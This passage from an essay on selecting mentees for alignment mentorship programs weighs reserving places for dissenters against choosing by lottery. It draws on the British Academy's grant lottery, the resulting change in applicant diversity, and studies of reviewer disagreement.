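Many mentors take only one or two people, so reserving a place in every stream for someone who disagrees with the mentor would be excessive. A program could instead reserve a few places across the whole cohort and ask for mentors willing to fill them. It would then need to decide who counts as a dissenter. Applicants could exaggerate their disagreement to get a less competitive place, and mentors could choose the dissenter who disagrees least.

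A program could rely on opinions that applicants published before it announced the reserved places. The critic might qualify on that basis, but a newcomer who had never published their doubts would not. An anonymous survey before applicants know about the reserved places would include more people, but it would work for only one cohort because later applicants would have heard about the places.

### Drawing lots

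A mentor could also decide which applicants are good enough and choose among them by lottery. This limits the effect of small preferences and of differences in how well the mentor can judge people, because applicants don't have to rank at the top to get in.

A lottery can make selection fairer but lower the average ability of those admitted. In the example where the mentor alone gives the familiar group 83% of places, drawing lots among the top 10% of applicants reduces that group's share to 73%, but average ability falls from 1.51 to 1.26. Drawing among the top third reduces the share to 55% and average ability to 0.76. Adding a rival grader gives a better result on both measures. A lottery makes more sense when graders can't tell the remaining applicants apart, which may often be the case. Wang cites a study of Australian grants in which 59% of the 620 funded applications would sometimes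 have gone unfunded with different reviewers.

Several research funders already choose by lottery among applicants who meet a quality threshold. The British Academy began doing this in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences, and about half of its applicants pass the threshold. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that, after four rounds, the non-white share had risen from 25% to 35% among applicants and from 19% to 34% among winners.

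About half of the increase among winners seems to come from the change in who applied. Non-white scholars' share of grants had been 0.76 times their share of applications, and at that ratio their share of grants would have risen only to about 27%. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, hadn't expected that announcing a lottery would attract people who had previously ruled themselves out. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) used the Academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and found that about 500 more people applied each year.

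A lottery might attract alignment dissenters in the same way, but scholars who expect prejudice because of their ethnicity differ from people who think a mentor's research is mistaken. Shah also said that the lottery funded more ideas that "go against the stream", though the article gives no figures. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026) lists the lottery among its continuing innovations.

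The best-known objection to a lottery is that a weak applicant can beat a much stronger one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lottery among everyone above a threshold can fund one proposal and reject a clearly better one. A mentor could avoid the worst cases by admitting outstanding applicants directly and drawing lots only among those who are hard to rank.

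A lottery is also riskier for mentors than for funders like the British Academy, because a mentor who draws an unsuitable mentee has to meet them every week for three months. Applicants could exploit a lottery by entering as many streams as possible with applications that are just good enough. Mentors could get around it by setting the bar so high that only as many people pass as there are places. Reviewers may also prefer not to decide by chance. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels that were free to draw lots in close cases did so for only 8 of 134 applications.
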